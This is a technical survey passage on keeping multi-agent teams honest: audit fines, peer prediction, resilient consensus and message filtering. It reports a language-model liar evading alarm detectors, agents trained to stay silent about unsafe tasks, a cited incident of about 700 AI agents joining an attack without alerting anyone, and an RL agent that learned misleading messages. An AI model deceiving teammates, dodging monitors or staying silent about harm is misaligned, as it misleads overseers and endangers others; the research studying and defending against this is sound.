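The language-model team suffered less damage than the scripted team at every budget, as the theory predicts for a team that checks more. Neighbours checked 60% to 70% of the liar's records in the language-model team, compared with about 37% in the scripted team. In one case damage slightly exceeded the bound, 59 against 55, but with a standard error of 16 this could easily be chance.

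In another experiment, a language model played the liar. Its instructions described both detectors, stated the alarm budget and gave a running count of the alarms it had caused. The model found that large lies worked best, but it told roughly 12 per survey regardless of its budget. It caused at least ten extra alarms in each survey and did between 48 and 118 units of damage. The scripted liar did similar damage to the same kind of team with about one extra alarm. A team that counted alarms would have caught the language-model liar before the survey ended.

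### Keeping checks until reporting closes

A liar can avoid the trade-off between damage and alarms by waiting. Every entry on the shared map names the robot that made it, so the liar can work out how many measurements its neighbours have left. Once they have none, they can't check its remaining records, and it can put the largest possible error in every one without causing an alarm. The scripted liar in the experiments did this whenever it could.

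Anand and Pappas's remedy is to set a deadline for new records and make every robot save some of its checks until after it. The liar then can't add anything once the final checks begin. If each neighbour j keeps R_j checks in reserve and has at most E_j records to choose from, every record has a checking probability of at least

q ≥ 1 − e^(−Σ R_j/E_j)

If three neighbours each choose from 20 records, reserving eight checks per neighbour guarantees about 70%. The robots in the experiments could spare five checks per neighbour, which would guarantee only 53%.

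No method of choosing records can make up for a reserve that is too small. If the liar can still make ten records after its neighbours have used all their other checks, they need at least seven reserved checks between them to reach 70% on those records. They need 24 in the example because they don't know which robot is lying and have to spread their checks across all the robots' work.

The protocol has to require the reserve, because the robots' own behavior can't guarantee it. Given the same instructions, individual language-model robots made anywhere from one to 13 checks in a survey. Anand and Pappas prove that the reserve works under their assumptions, but they didn't include the deadline in their experiments. The reserve also delays the result, since the team can't rely on the map until the robots have finished the reserved checks.

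## Making honest reports pay

Checks take time and measurements, so a group can rarely check every report. If each check can lead to a penalty, a few checks may be enough, because a radio has no reason to lie if it would lose more than it gains by lying. Penalties and payments have no effect on faulty radios.

### How large a fine must be

Suppose a lie gains a radio g, the centre audits each report with probability a, and the fine for a false report is F. If audits never make mistakes, lying doesn't pay when

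a · F > g

If the centre audits one round in twenty, the fine must exceed 20g. In practice it has to be larger, because an audit usually reveals the state of the channel and not what the radio observed. In the nine-radio example, a radio that senses "idle" is wrong 10% of the time if it reports "idle" and 90% of the time if it reports "busy". Lying therefore raises its chance of a fine by only 0.8 per audit, so the condition becomes 0.8 · a · F > g, and the fine must exceed 25g.

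An honest radio then pays 0.125g per round on average for its sensing errors. The centre can return this amount to every radio as a flat payment, which doesn't weaken the deterrent because liars receive it too. If poor reception means a radio is right only 70% of the time, the fine must be 50g, and honest errors cost the radio 0.75g per round.

The condition applies to each lie separately, so it also deters radios that lie too rarely for a trust score to catch quickly. But the centre has to set the fine high enough to deter the most profitable lie, and it can't collect more than the radio has at stake. If each radio leaves a deposit of 10g, the centre must audit at least 12.5% of reports. Fines won't deter a radio that can rejoin under a new name without a deposit.

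### Collisions that reveal a lie but not the liar

In *Attack Prevention for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks*, Duan, Min and colleagues (2012) use collisions with the channel's owner as an audit that requires no resources from the centre. The attackers in their model work together and overhear every honest report before sending their own. The centre uses the OR rule, so one "busy" report closes the channel. The owner charges every radio for each collision. In a longer version of the paper, Duan and colleagues (2011) explain that the owner may be unable to tell which radios transmitted.

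Without further penalties, the attackers take the whole channel. When all the radios sense "idle", one attacker reports "busy", the honest radios wait, and the attackers transmit. The honest radios are still penalized when the attackers collide with the owner.

Such a collision proves that a dishonest radio transmitted, since honest ones would have stayed silent after the centre declared the channel busy, but it doesn't show which radio it was. Duan and colleagues' direct punishment therefore fines every radio, including the honest ones. If the fine is large enough, no attacker that calculates its gains will risk transmitting, so the fine is never charged.

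The size of that fine follows from the audit condition. Suppose one of the nine radios is an attacker and all nine sense "idle". If it reports honestly, it gets a ninth of the time slot, and if it lies it gets all of it, so the gain is 8/9 of a slot. The lie comes to light only if the owner is transmitting and all nine radios missed it. With a channel that is idle half the time, the odds against this are 9⁹ to 1, or about 387 million to 1. The fine must therefore exceed 8/9 · 9⁹, or 344 million slots of channel time. The owner's own charge for a collision doesn't affect this result, because the attacker would transmit in either case. For M attackers among N radios, the general condition is

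fine > (1/M − 1/N) · (P_I / (1 − P_I)) · ((1 − P_f) / P_m)ᴺ

where P_I is the share of rounds in which the channel is idle, P_f is a radio's false-alarm probability, and P_m is its chance of missing the owner. (A second condition covers attackers that transmit even after some radio has sensed "busy", but it is weaker here.)

| Radios, one of them an attacker | Chance that a lie causes a collision | Fine needed, in slots |
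|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 730 | 486 |
| 5 | 1 in 59,000 | 47,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 4.8 million | 4.1 million |
| 9 | 1 in 387 million | 344 million |

The fine must be larger when there are more honest radios, because the attacker overhears their reports and becomes surer that the channel is free. It can be smaller when there are more attackers, because they share one channel but are each fined. Duan and colleagues therefore recommend setting the fine for a single attacker. With the error rates they use for 11 radios, the fine is about 630 billion slots.

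Direct punishment provably prevents every attack in the model, but no real network could collect such a fine. Catching attackers more often would be more practical. If the centre listened for its own members after announcing "busy" and caught an unauthorized transmission one time in a hundred, a fine of 89 slots would be enough. A majority vote would also help, because one false report couldn't close a channel that the other eight radios reported as idle.

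Fining everyone also lets a vandal that doesn't care about fines get the honest radios fined by transmitting over the owner. If the vandal only wants to keep the others off the channel, it can report "busy" and stay silent, so no collision occurs to trigger a fine.

### Ending cooperation instead of charging a fine

Where the centre can't collect fines, Duan and colleagues propose an indirect punishment, in which the centre permanently stops collecting reports after the first such collision. Each attacker then loses access to the honest radios' observations. If the owner's charge for collisions is high, a lone radio's readings are too unreliable for it to risk transmitting.

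This threat works only on attackers that care enough about the future. Duan and colleagues measure this with a discount factor δ, the present value of one unit of reward in the next slot. An attacker with a δ of 0 considers only the current slot, while one with a δ close to 1 cares about later slots almost as much as the current one. Honesty is in an attacker's interest if δ exceeds a threshold that depends on how often the punishment would occur.

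For a network of three radios with one attacker and an owner's charge of 50 slots per collision, the threshold for δ is 0.9998. The attacker has to look about 5,000 slots ahead, which is less than three hours if each slot lasts two seconds. With nine radios and a charge of 10 million slots, δ must be within about one part in 20 billion of 1, so the attacker would have to plan more than 1,300 years ahead. The theorem still holds, but in a network of this size the threat is carried out too rarely to deter anyone.

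A large group of attackers also loses less when cooperation ends, because its members can still pool their own readings. The honest radios lose cooperative sensing even though they took no part in the attack.

### Linking access to reports

In *Thwarting Intelligent Malicious Behaviors in Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2015), the centre has no long record of any radio. It treats radios whose reports were in the minority as suspicious, without waiting for a collision. It can ignore a suspicious radio's reports for a number of rounds or refuse it a share of the channel.

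Neither penalty works alone against a selfish radio under the OR rule. If the centre only refuses access, the radio can close the channel by falsely reporting "busy" and then transmit without permission. If the centre only ignores reports, the radio loses nothing by lying, because it gets its normal share when the lie is ignored and the whole channel when it isn't. Using both penalties works because ignoring the report keeps the channel open for the others, while refusing access denies the liar a share.

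The two penalties affect honest radios differently. Refusing a radio access wastes no transmission time, because the other radios use its turn, and all honest radios face the same risk of losing one. Ignoring a radio's reports makes the group's decisions less accurate. By Wang and colleagues' formula, with eight honest radios that are each wrong 10% of the time, each round of exclusion leaves an average of 0.8 honest reports out of the decision, so ignoring each dissenter for five rounds leaves out an average of four of the eight.

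The exclusion should therefore last just long enough to make lying unprofitable. Wang and colleagues simulated five radios, one of them selfish. As they lengthened the exclusion, the honest radios' benefit jumped once the selfish radio stopped lying, then declined as the centre ignored more honest reports. The improvement was much smaller when a malicious radio replaced the selfish one.

In larger simulations, the combined penalties did almost as well as a centre that could detect every false report. An alternative that suspended all cooperation for a while after each suspected lie did worse as the network grew, because ordinary sensing errors kept triggering it. The method assumes that false reporters are a small minority and that the centre knows roughly how many there are.

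### Paying for agreement when nobody learns the truth

Peer prediction can be used when no collision or trusted sensor shows whether a report was true. It pays an agent according to how its report relates to other agents' reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) for product reviews, where a buyer's experience is private and there may be no official measure of quality.

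Paying for agreement alone can discourage honesty. Suppose the channel is busy 95% of the time and a radio senses "idle". The channel's owner is still transmitting with probability 0.68, so another radio will report "busy" with probability 0.64. If the centre pays for matching reports, the radio earns more on average by reporting "busy", and the centre never learns about the rare idle rounds.

Miller and colleagues' centre instead turns each report into a prediction of what another radio will say, then pays for the accuracy of the prediction. In this example, an "idle" report implies that the other radio will say "busy" with probability 0.643, and a "busy" report implies 0.895. One suitable payment, the logarithmic scoring rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the other radio's actual report. A radio that has sensed "idle" can expect these payments:

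- if it reports "idle": 0.643 · ln 0.643 + 0.357 · ln 0.357 = −0.65
- if it reports "busy": 0.643 · ln 0.895 + 0.357 · ln 0.105 = −0.88

The honest report pays more, and adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing the difference between them. The radio doesn't have to calculate anything, but it must trust the centre's calculation. The centre has to know how often the channel is busy and how accurate the radios are. A radio that has extra information, such as the owner's broadcast schedule, may gain by distorting its report. Miller and colleagues suggest letting agents state such knowledge before they observe anything.

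Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, but not the only one. If the radios all agree to skip sensing and always report "busy", each earns ln 0.895, or −0.11, which is more than the average of −0.38 for honest reporting.

### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the reward for always giving the same answer by comparing reports across rounds. They had in mind people who label images or grade one another's coursework, and who might save effort by calling everything "good". Applied to the radios, the method has three steps:

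1. The centre pairs radio 4 with another radio chosen at random and gives it 1 point if their reports for round 12 match.
2. It takes radio 4's report from a second round and the other radio's report from a third, and subtracts 1 point if those match.
3. It multiplies the result by a payment scale β.

The subtraction removes the agreement to be expected from two radios that merely say "busy" equally often. In the running example, with a channel that is busy half the time, two honest radios match in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of rounds. Their reports from different rounds match only 50% of the time, so honesty earns 0.32 on average. (A closed formula in the paper gives half this amount because it lacks a factor of 2.)

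| What the radio does | What the others do | Match, same round | Match, different rounds | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | Report honestly | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Always says "busy" | Always say "busy" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always says "busy" | Report honestly | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Inverts every report | Report honestly | 18% | 50% | −0.32 |
| Inverts every report | Invert every report | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |

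A single lie lowers the radio's expected points from 0.32 to −0.32. For this loss to outweigh a gain of g, the scale β must be at least g / 0.64, or about 1.6g. The centre must know how accurate the radios are to choose the scale, but not to calculate the points.

A predictable channel needs larger payments, especially to deter one kind of lie. If the channel is busy 95% of the time, a radio loses 0.43 points for a false "busy" report but only 0.07 for a false "idle" report. Deterring a vandal that gains g from a false "idle" report would take payments scaled by about 14g. The compared rounds also have to be far enough apart that the channel's state in one is independent of its state in another.

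*Peer Truth Serum* (2017), by Faltings and colleagues, addresses the same problem for crowds that report measurements, such as readings from privately owned sensors. It pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the report is. On the channel that is busy 95% of the time, 14% of honest reports are "idle", so a match on "idle" pays 1 / 0.14, or 7.1, and a match on "busy" pays 1 / 0.86, or 1.2. A radio that senses "idle" then earns an average of 2.6 for reporting "idle" and 0.7 for reporting "busy". The frequencies have to follow the current reports, because if they stayed fixed, all the radios could earn 7.1 a round by always reporting "idle".

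Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, reporters earn at least as much when they are all honest as in any other equilibrium, as long as they can't tell the tasks apart beforehand. But they earn just as much if they all invert their reports, although Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this risky and unlikely. And if no radio is sensing, none can gain by starting to sense alone, because it has no informative report to match.

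They solve the second problem with trusted reporters. If a radio's partner is sometimes a trusted sensor, sensing honestly earns something even when all the others are lazy, and the centre doesn't need to know which reporters are trustworthy. Dasgupta and Ghosh stress that any positive share of trusted partners is enough. But a small share requires a large payment scale, β. If the trusted sensor is the partner in 5% of comparisons, a radio that senses honestly while the others are lazy earns only 0.016 points, so β must be more than 62 times the cost of sensing.

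### Who pays, and what colluders can earn

With the scale set at g / 0.64, each honest radio earns g/2 per round, so the centre pays nine radios 4.5g to prevent lies worth g each. If a lie wins a whole slot, the centre pays the value of 4.5 slots for each slot it protects. Fines are much cheaper, because honest radios can get their fines back and, once radios stop lying, the centre pays only for audits.

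Miller and colleagues show how a group of at least three can fund its own payments. Each radio pays the amount earned by another radio whose earnings it can't influence through its own reports. The total is then zero, and equally accurate radios break even on average. But a radio with poor reception that is right only 70% of the time earns 0.16 points per round and pays out 0.32, so it loses by taking part even though it is honest. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a deposit so that radios don't leave when they owe money, but a radio that expects to lose may never join.

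Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that reporters don't know their partners and so can't collude with them. Radios in a fixed network could easily break this assumption. Suppose all nine agree to say "busy" in even-numbered rounds and "idle" in odd-numbered ones, without sensing at all. Their reports always match within a round and match half the time across rounds, so each radio scores 0.5 points instead of 0.32. The scheme scores higher than honesty only if at least seven of the nine join, because members of a smaller group would have too many honest partners.

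If the radios fund the payments themselves, collusion by all of them brings in no extra money, although it still saves them the effort of sensing. A smaller group can gain only at the expense of the others. False majorities also remain a problem. When five of the nine radios are inverters, the inverters earn 0 points on average and the honest radios lose 0.08. Peer prediction therefore has the same weakness as trust scores that use the group as their reference.

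Reports about an agent's own needs require a different method, because no other agent has observed those needs. If a centre allocates channels by asking how much each radio values them, it can charge each radio for the loss its presence causes the others, so that each radio does best by answering truthfully. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (Lyu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) shows how a designer can learn such charges by reinforcement learning.

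### Penalties that reward honesty without teaching it

All these methods give honesty the highest reward and assume that agents will learn to be honest. A learning agent may not, because it changes its behaviour in small steps. If each step towards honesty lowers its reward, it can stay dishonest even though complete honesty would bring a higher reward.

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, study this problem in teams of agents that can report unsafe work. Part of their motivation was an incident in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. In the transcripts that investigators read, they found no agent that had tried to alert a person.

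In the game, several agents witness each task, and any of them can stop it by reporting it. The team earns a reward for every completed task, safe or unsafe, so training without audits teaches the agents to stay silent. An auditor then starts checking agents at random and fines those that kept silent about an unsafe task, which reduces the team's reward.

Suppose all the agents share one policy and each independently stays silent with probability p. If every task has k witnesses, it goes ahead only when all k are silent, which has probability pᵏ. The team's expected reward from unsafe tasks is

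J(p) = B · pᵏ − D · p

where B is the total reward for completing the tasks and D is the total expected fine when everyone is silent. If D is larger than B, the audit condition holds for the team as a whole, and reporting everything (p = 0) is the best policy. With B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4, the reward changes as follows:

| Chance of silence, p | Unsafe tasks completed | Expected fines | Team's reward |
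|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 1.35 | −0.69 |
| 0.72 | 27% | 1.08 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A silent team that begins to report 10% of the time makes its reward worse. With four witnesses, occasional reports stop 34% of the tasks, which costs the team 0.34, but they reduce the fines by only 0.15. Training therefore pushes the team back towards silence. The direction changes where the slope of J is zero:

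k · B · pᵏ⁻¹ = D, so p = (1.5 / 4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.72

A team learns to report if it starts below 0.72 and to stay silent if it starts above. To remove this trap, D must exceed k · B, which is 4 in the example, although reporting is the better policy whenever D is above 1. Extra witnesses make an unsafe task more likely to be stopped once agents report, but they also make it harder for a silent team to start reporting.

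### Ways out of the trap

The auditor could make all the agents act on a single random draw, so that they report or stay silent together. A task then goes ahead with probability p instead of p⁴, and the reward becomes (B − D) · p. With D above B, the reward now rises whenever the agents become less likely to stay silent.

Another way to encourage honest reports is to give the four witnesses of a task separate policies and concentrate the fines on one of them. An expected fine just above 1 makes that witness learn to report regardless of what the others do. Its reports stop the task, so the other three no longer gain from silence, and even a small fine teaches them to report. Spreading a total of 1.5 evenly would fail, because each witness would avoid only 0.375 in expected fines by reporting, while the team would lose 1.

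Changing when the fine applies can also help. Casheekar and Tangirala give a two-witness example in which fining silence only when the unsafe task is completed removes the trap without changing the total fine. In the four-witness example, the reward would become (1 − 1.5) · p⁴, which also improves with every step away from silence.

They tested the first two remedies on small neural networks trained by a standard reinforcement learning method. Each team had 64 agents and 128 tasks, with four or eight witnesses per task, and had already learned silence. The agents faced some situations in which every task was unsafe and others in which every task was legitimate, and had to learn from their rewards which was which. A run counted as a full recovery if the team completed less than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones. The budget for audits was the same in every row:

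| Arrangement | Unsafe tasks completed | Full recoveries in 48 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses of the same task in separate networks | 51% | 9 |
| Networks of the same sizes, agents shuffled among them | 85% | 0 |
| Witnesses in separate networks, audits spread evenly | Over 99.9% | 0 |
| One network for all, independent decisions | Over 99.9% | 0 |
| One network for all, single shared draw | Under 0.01% | 48 |

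Separating the witnesses reduced unsafe completions by 34 percentage points compared with the shuffled networks. But fewer than one run in five recovered fully, and eight of the nine that did had witness networks in which the agents form a ring. Part of the advantage also came from audits designed for the separated witnesses. When the shuffled networks received audits designed for them, the gap narrowed to 26 points, and with twice the budget it was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

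Where the fines fell mattered more consistently. In a second experiment, all teams had separated witnesses and the same budget, and each way of placing the audits had 192 runs. Unsafe completions were nearly 100% when the auditor spread the audits evenly, but fell to 57% when the audits gave one group after another enough reason to report. Even so, only 22 of those 192 runs recovered fully.

Much of the difficulty was that silent agents almost never tried reporting. In a typical run, a batch of training episodes had an 82% chance of containing no report of an unsafe task, and so nothing for the agents to learn from. Training for four times as long raised the number of full recoveries from 8 to 14 in a subset of 24 runs. With eight times the audit budget, 44 of 48 runs with separated witnesses recovered, as did 35 of 48 with a single shared network and independent decisions.

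Starting with more frequent reports caused the opposite problem. When Casheekar and Tangirala reset the teams so that agents started out silent 75% of the time, most teams with eight witnesses per task learned to stop legitimate tasks as well. The other witnesses' reports had already stopped those tasks, so an agent gained little by staying silent about them.

The single shared draw did best by far, but it makes every agent on the team act the same way. In these experiments the tasks in any one situation were either all unsafe or all legitimate, so the right choice was always to stop all of them or none. Casheekar and Tangirala have not tested a team that works on both kinds at once, where agents would need to report some tasks and leave others alone.

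## Judging messages without a central collector

A fusion centre can compare nine reports before it decides. Many teams have no fusion centre, because their members are too far apart or because no member has the authority to decide for the rest. Each agent then receives messages only from its neighbours, the agents within range, and has to judge those messages on its own.

With so few messages, an agent can easily hear mostly from false agents. If a fifth of all agents are false and scattered at random, about one in ten agents with three neighbours has at least two false ones. Honest agents also pass on what they have learned from others, so a false value can arrive in a correctly signed message from an honest neighbour.

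### One radio that never updates

In averaging consensus, agents reach agreement by repeatedly replacing their own value with an average:

xᵢ(t + 1) = [xᵢ(t) + Σ xⱼ(t)] / (1 + number of neighbours), summed over the neighbours j

Suppose the nine radios stand in a three-by-three grid, and each exchanges values with the radios directly beside, above and below it. A radio's value is its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the channel is busy. The middle radio starts at 0 and the other eight at 1. If all nine follow the rule, they settle at 0.85. If the middle radio never updates and keeps sending 0, the others follow it down:

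| Round | Four radios next to the middle | Four corner radios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The values stop changing only when every honest radio's value equals the average of its neighbourhood. For the honest radio with the highest value, that requires all its neighbours to have the same value, and their neighbours too, all the way to the middle radio at 0, so the highest value must also be 0. The same argument applies to any connected network with one stubborn agent, though a larger network takes longer to settle. The lie also becomes harder to notice over time, because the honest values move towards it.

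### Discarding the extremes

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, give each agent a trimming rule that needs only its neighbours' values. The designer chooses F, the number of false agents to tolerate. In every round, each agent

1. discards the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F
2. discards the F lowest of the values below its own in the same way
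3. averages the remaining values with its own.

This resembles the trimmed mean at a fusion centre, except that an agent never discards its own value. In the grid with F = 1, the middle radio's neighbours discard its 0, and all eight honest radios stay at 1.

But trimming can stop honest radios from agreeing. Suppose all nine are honest, the top row holds 0 and the other two rows hold 1. Each radio has at most one neighbour with a different value and discards that value as a possible lie, so no radio ever changes its value.

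Adding links doesn't always help. In one example, two groups of four robots are linked so that each robot exchanges values with the other three in its group and with one partner in the other. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, every robot again discards the only value that differs from its own. Yet this network is well connected by the usual measure, since an attacker would have to remove four robots to cut it in two.

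LeBlanc and colleagues therefore use a different measure, called robustness. For any two groups of agents that don't overlap, it counts the agents that have at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group. The network is robust enough if, for every such pair, the count includes all the members of one group or at least F + 1 agents across both. An agent with F + 1 outside neighbours can't discard all their values if they lie on the same side of its own, so it has to change its value. If F + 1 agents are in this position, at least one is honest.

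LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient when each false agent sends the same value to all its neighbours, as in a radio broadcast. Nine radios that can all hear one another can then tolerate four false ones, but only two if false radios can send different values to different neighbours. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) later put the theorem through a computer proof checker, which revealed imprecisely placed quantifiers in the statement and several gaps in the original proof.

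The theorem promises only that the honest agents will agree on some value within the range of their starting values. Suppose all nine radios hear one another, F is 4, and four false radios always send 0. Four honest radios start at 0.9, and a fifth, behind a hill, starts at 0.1. The fifth discards the four zeros and the four high values, so it never moves. The others discard the zeros but keep the 0.1, which gradually pulls them down to 0.1. Trimming has worked as the theorem says, and the group still misses the owner. (The median at a fusion centre would also be 0.1.)

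### Evidence from the signal itself

Trimming uses only the values in the messages. *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Gil and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each transmission also carries physical evidence about its sender. For example, the direction of incoming radio signals can suggest that several supposed robots are really one transmitter, as in a Sybil attack.

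Each message from agent j gives the receiver i a noisy trust observation α between 0 and 1. Its average is above ½ for honest senders and below ½ for false ones. The receiver adds up the differences:

βᵢⱼ(t) = Σ (αᵢⱼ(k) − ½), summed over the rounds k up to t

It trusts the sender as long as β is at least zero. In the paper's simulations, α was spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.75 for honest senders and between 0.25 and 0.65 for false ones. Judging a sender from a single observation would be wrong 37.5% of the time, but using the sum of 30 observations would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

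Some links work in only one direction, so an agent may send data to agents it can't hear. It judges those agents by averaging the opinions of the neighbours it trusts. False agents can send any opinion, but they lose their influence once direct evidence exposes them. The errors they introduced then fade as correct opinions spread from honest agents that can hear the agent being judged.

Akgün and colleagues prove that every honest agent eventually classifies all the others correctly if honest agents can reach one another through honest agents alone and each false agent is heard by at least one honest agent. The honest agents don't have to be a majority, because the physical evidence doesn't depend on what the others say. In 500 simulated runs, 40 honest agents faced 60 false ones that always sent the opposite of the truth about everyone. The honest agents needed 58 rounds on average when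 random links connected them, and 113 when they formed a ring, where information had to travel further.

A four-agent example shows why at least one honest agent must be able to hear each false agent. Two honest agents can hear one false agent but not its accomplice. Before they identify the false agent they can hear, it convinces both of them that its accomplice is honest. They then stop listening to it and average only each other's opinions of the accomplice, which are both wrong, so they never correct the mistake. This happened in all ten trials.

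The theorem also depends on a physical signal that distinguishes honest senders from dishonest ones. A signal's direction may reveal that one robot is using several identities, but a robot that uses a single identity and lies about a blocked corridor would transmit just like an honest one.

### Learning whom to ignore

Agents can use reinforcement learning to choose which neighbours to trust, without physical evidence, if they can tell from the reward who is harmful. *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called Reinforcement Learning-based Trusted Consensus. Agents on a square grid try to agree on a bit whose correct value is 1. Reliable agents start with the correct bit 70% to 100% of the time, and unreliable ones always send 0. In each round, an agent picks at random from its own bit and the bits of the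 neighbours it trusts.

If all agents trust each other, an agent's chance of holding a 1 changes exactly as the values do in averaging consensus. The table above therefore also gives the chance that each reliable agent is still right when one unreliable agent is in the middle of a three-by-three grid.

Every agent starts an episode by trusting all its neighbours, and in each round it may switch its trust in one neighbour on or off. It earns +1 if it and all its neighbours hold the correct bit, and −1 otherwise. Over 20,000 episodes of 30 rounds each, it learns which trust settings bring the most reward.

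On a grid of 16 agents, a larger share of reliable agents held the correct bit when agents learned whom to trust than when they trusted everyone, and the difference was statistically significant. With a quarter of the agents unreliable, performance stayed similar as the grid grew to 100 agents. But the learned trust was quite inaccurate. Agents ignored many reliable neighbours and often listened to neighbours that ignored them. Fung and colleagues attribute this to each agent learning separately. The task may also have contributed, because an agent's own starting bit was right at least 70% of the time, so ignoring everyone was already a fair strategy.

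The reward rule may have made learning harder still. As printed, it gives an agent −1 unless every neighbour holds a 1, which an unreliable neighbour never does. An agent with an unreliable neighbour would therefore always receive −1 and have nothing to learn from, unless the experiments left unreliable neighbours out of the rule.

Trust learned this way is tied to the environment where it was learned. The policy's only input is the agent's current trust settings, so it can't react when a neighbour changes its behaviour. The reward also depends on the correct bit, which a designer can supply in a simulator but agents in the field usually don't have.

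### An agent that learns to mislead

Fung and colleagues wrote their unreliable agents' behaviour by hand. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Blumenkamp and Prorok showed that misleading messages can emerge from training alone. A team of agents learned to cover a map together, using messages whose meaning it also learned. One agent then trained for its own coverage instead of the team's. It learned to send messages that steered the others to its advantage, although nobody told it to deceive. When the others trained again with the misleading messages present, they learned to resist them, but this does not necessarily protect a team against a new deceptive agent.

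Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, repeated the coverage experiment with six agents on a grid of 24 by 24 cells. After 345 steps, the self-interested agent had covered 4.3 times as much as an average teammate. Its misleading messages removed the benefit of communication. After 58 steps, the whole team had covered 44.5% of the free cells, compared with 45.9% when the agents didn't communicate and 71.9% when all six cooperated.

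### Checking whether messages fit together

Mitchell and colleagues' defence uses the overlap between what nearby agents observe, which should make their messages similar. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability model of how quantities vary from place to place, to learn how similar the messages should be at each distance and direction between agents.

The receiver then compares explanations for the messages it has received. Each sender may be telling the truth, describing a plausible scene from somewhere else, or sending something no honest agent would send. The receiver uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that each sender is truthful, then multiplies the sender's influence by that probability. The number of explanations grows quickly with the number of possible liars. With eight agents, there are 17 explanations if at most one is lying and 577 if up to three are.

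In the coverage task, the filter compared with a simple median of the messages as follows:

| Team of six | Free cells covered after 58 steps |
|---|---|
| All cooperative, no filter | 71.9% |
| All cooperative, Gaussian-process filter | 70.4% |
| All cooperative, median of messages | 50.9% |
| One self-interested agent, no filter | 44.5% |
| One self-interested agent, median of messages | 55.9% |
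| One self-interested agent, Gaussian-process filter | 64.9% |
| One self-interested agent trained against the filter | 56.5% |

Using the median lowers an honest team's performance by 21 percentage points, because agents in different places have different things to report and the median discards most of them. The Gaussian-process filter hardly reduces performance. With the filter, the self-interested agent covered less than its teammates, and Mitchell and colleagues attribute the team's remaining loss to that agent's poor coverage rather than to its messages. But a self-interested agent that had trained against the filter still covered more than twice as much as an average teammate.

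In a second task, six agents decided whether a picture showed a car or an aeroplane, each seeing only a small patch of it. Without the filter, one liar reduced accuracy from 75% to 50%, no better than guessing. With the filter, accuracy was 75% against a liar unaware of any filter, 74% against one that kept its messages within the normal range, and 64% against one trained to beat the filter.

The receiver also has to allow for enough liars. With two liars among eight agents, accuracy was 58% when the filter allowed for at most one, 75% for up to two, and 74% for up to three. Overestimating did little harm here because the filter could still infer that fewer agents were lying, whereas a fusion centre that assumes exactly three liars cannot.

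### Repairing suspect messages

The Gaussian-process filter reduces the weight of a suspect message, so the receiver loses whatever was useful in it. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, try to recover the original message. One neural network, the detector, estimates the probability that each message is false. Another, the reconstructor, replaces each flagged message with an estimate of what the sender would have sent if it were honest.

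The designer trains both on examples that record which messages were false and what the originals were, so this defence needs a simulator or a set of known attacks. Recovery is possible because the attacker in the study adds a distortion to its honest message, leaving some of the original in place. If the attacker sent something unrelated instead, the defence could not recover the original.

Xue and colleagues tested three existing methods of learned communication:

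- In a hunting game with three agents, one false agent cut the team's score by 40% in one version and 33% in another. With the filter, the score climbed back towards its original level.
- In a traffic simulation, the success rate at an easy junction fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and recovered to 96.4%. On a harder map it went from 94.9% to 88.8% and back to 93.2%, but the results there varied too much between runs to be sure of the recovery.
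- In two StarCraft battles, the filter brought the win rate back to about 60% and 55% after a sharp fall.

In the hunting game, each honest agent received only two messages, one of them false. Voting could not have identified the false one, so a defence that learns what false messages look like has an advantage in very small teams.

That advantage shrinks if the attacker learns too. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and let the attacker train against it, the hunting team's score dropped again, by about 30% and 20% in the two versions. They then trained attackers and filters in turn, keeping the earlier ones, so that the final defence was a mixture of filters prepared for a range of attacks. This raised the average score in the hunting and StarCraft tests by 2% to 11% over a single filter.

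### Voting over subsets of messages

A filter trained against one set of attacks may fail against another. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) give a guarantee that holds whatever the false messages contain. They train a policy to choose an action from the agent's own observations and a random subset of k messages. In use, the agent runs this policy on every subset of k messages and combines the resulting actions.

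With 30 agents, each receives 29 messages. If three senders are false, 26 messages are honest, and a subset is clean if it contains none of the other three. The share of clean subsets is

C(26, k) / C(29, k)

| Messages per subset, k | Possible subsets | Clean subsets | Share clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 26 | 90% |
| 2 | 406 | 325 | 80% |
| 3 | 3,654 | 2,600 | 71% |
| 4 | 23,751 | 14,950 | 63% |
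| 5 | 118,755 | 65,780 | 55% |
| 6 | 475,020 | 230,230 | 48% |

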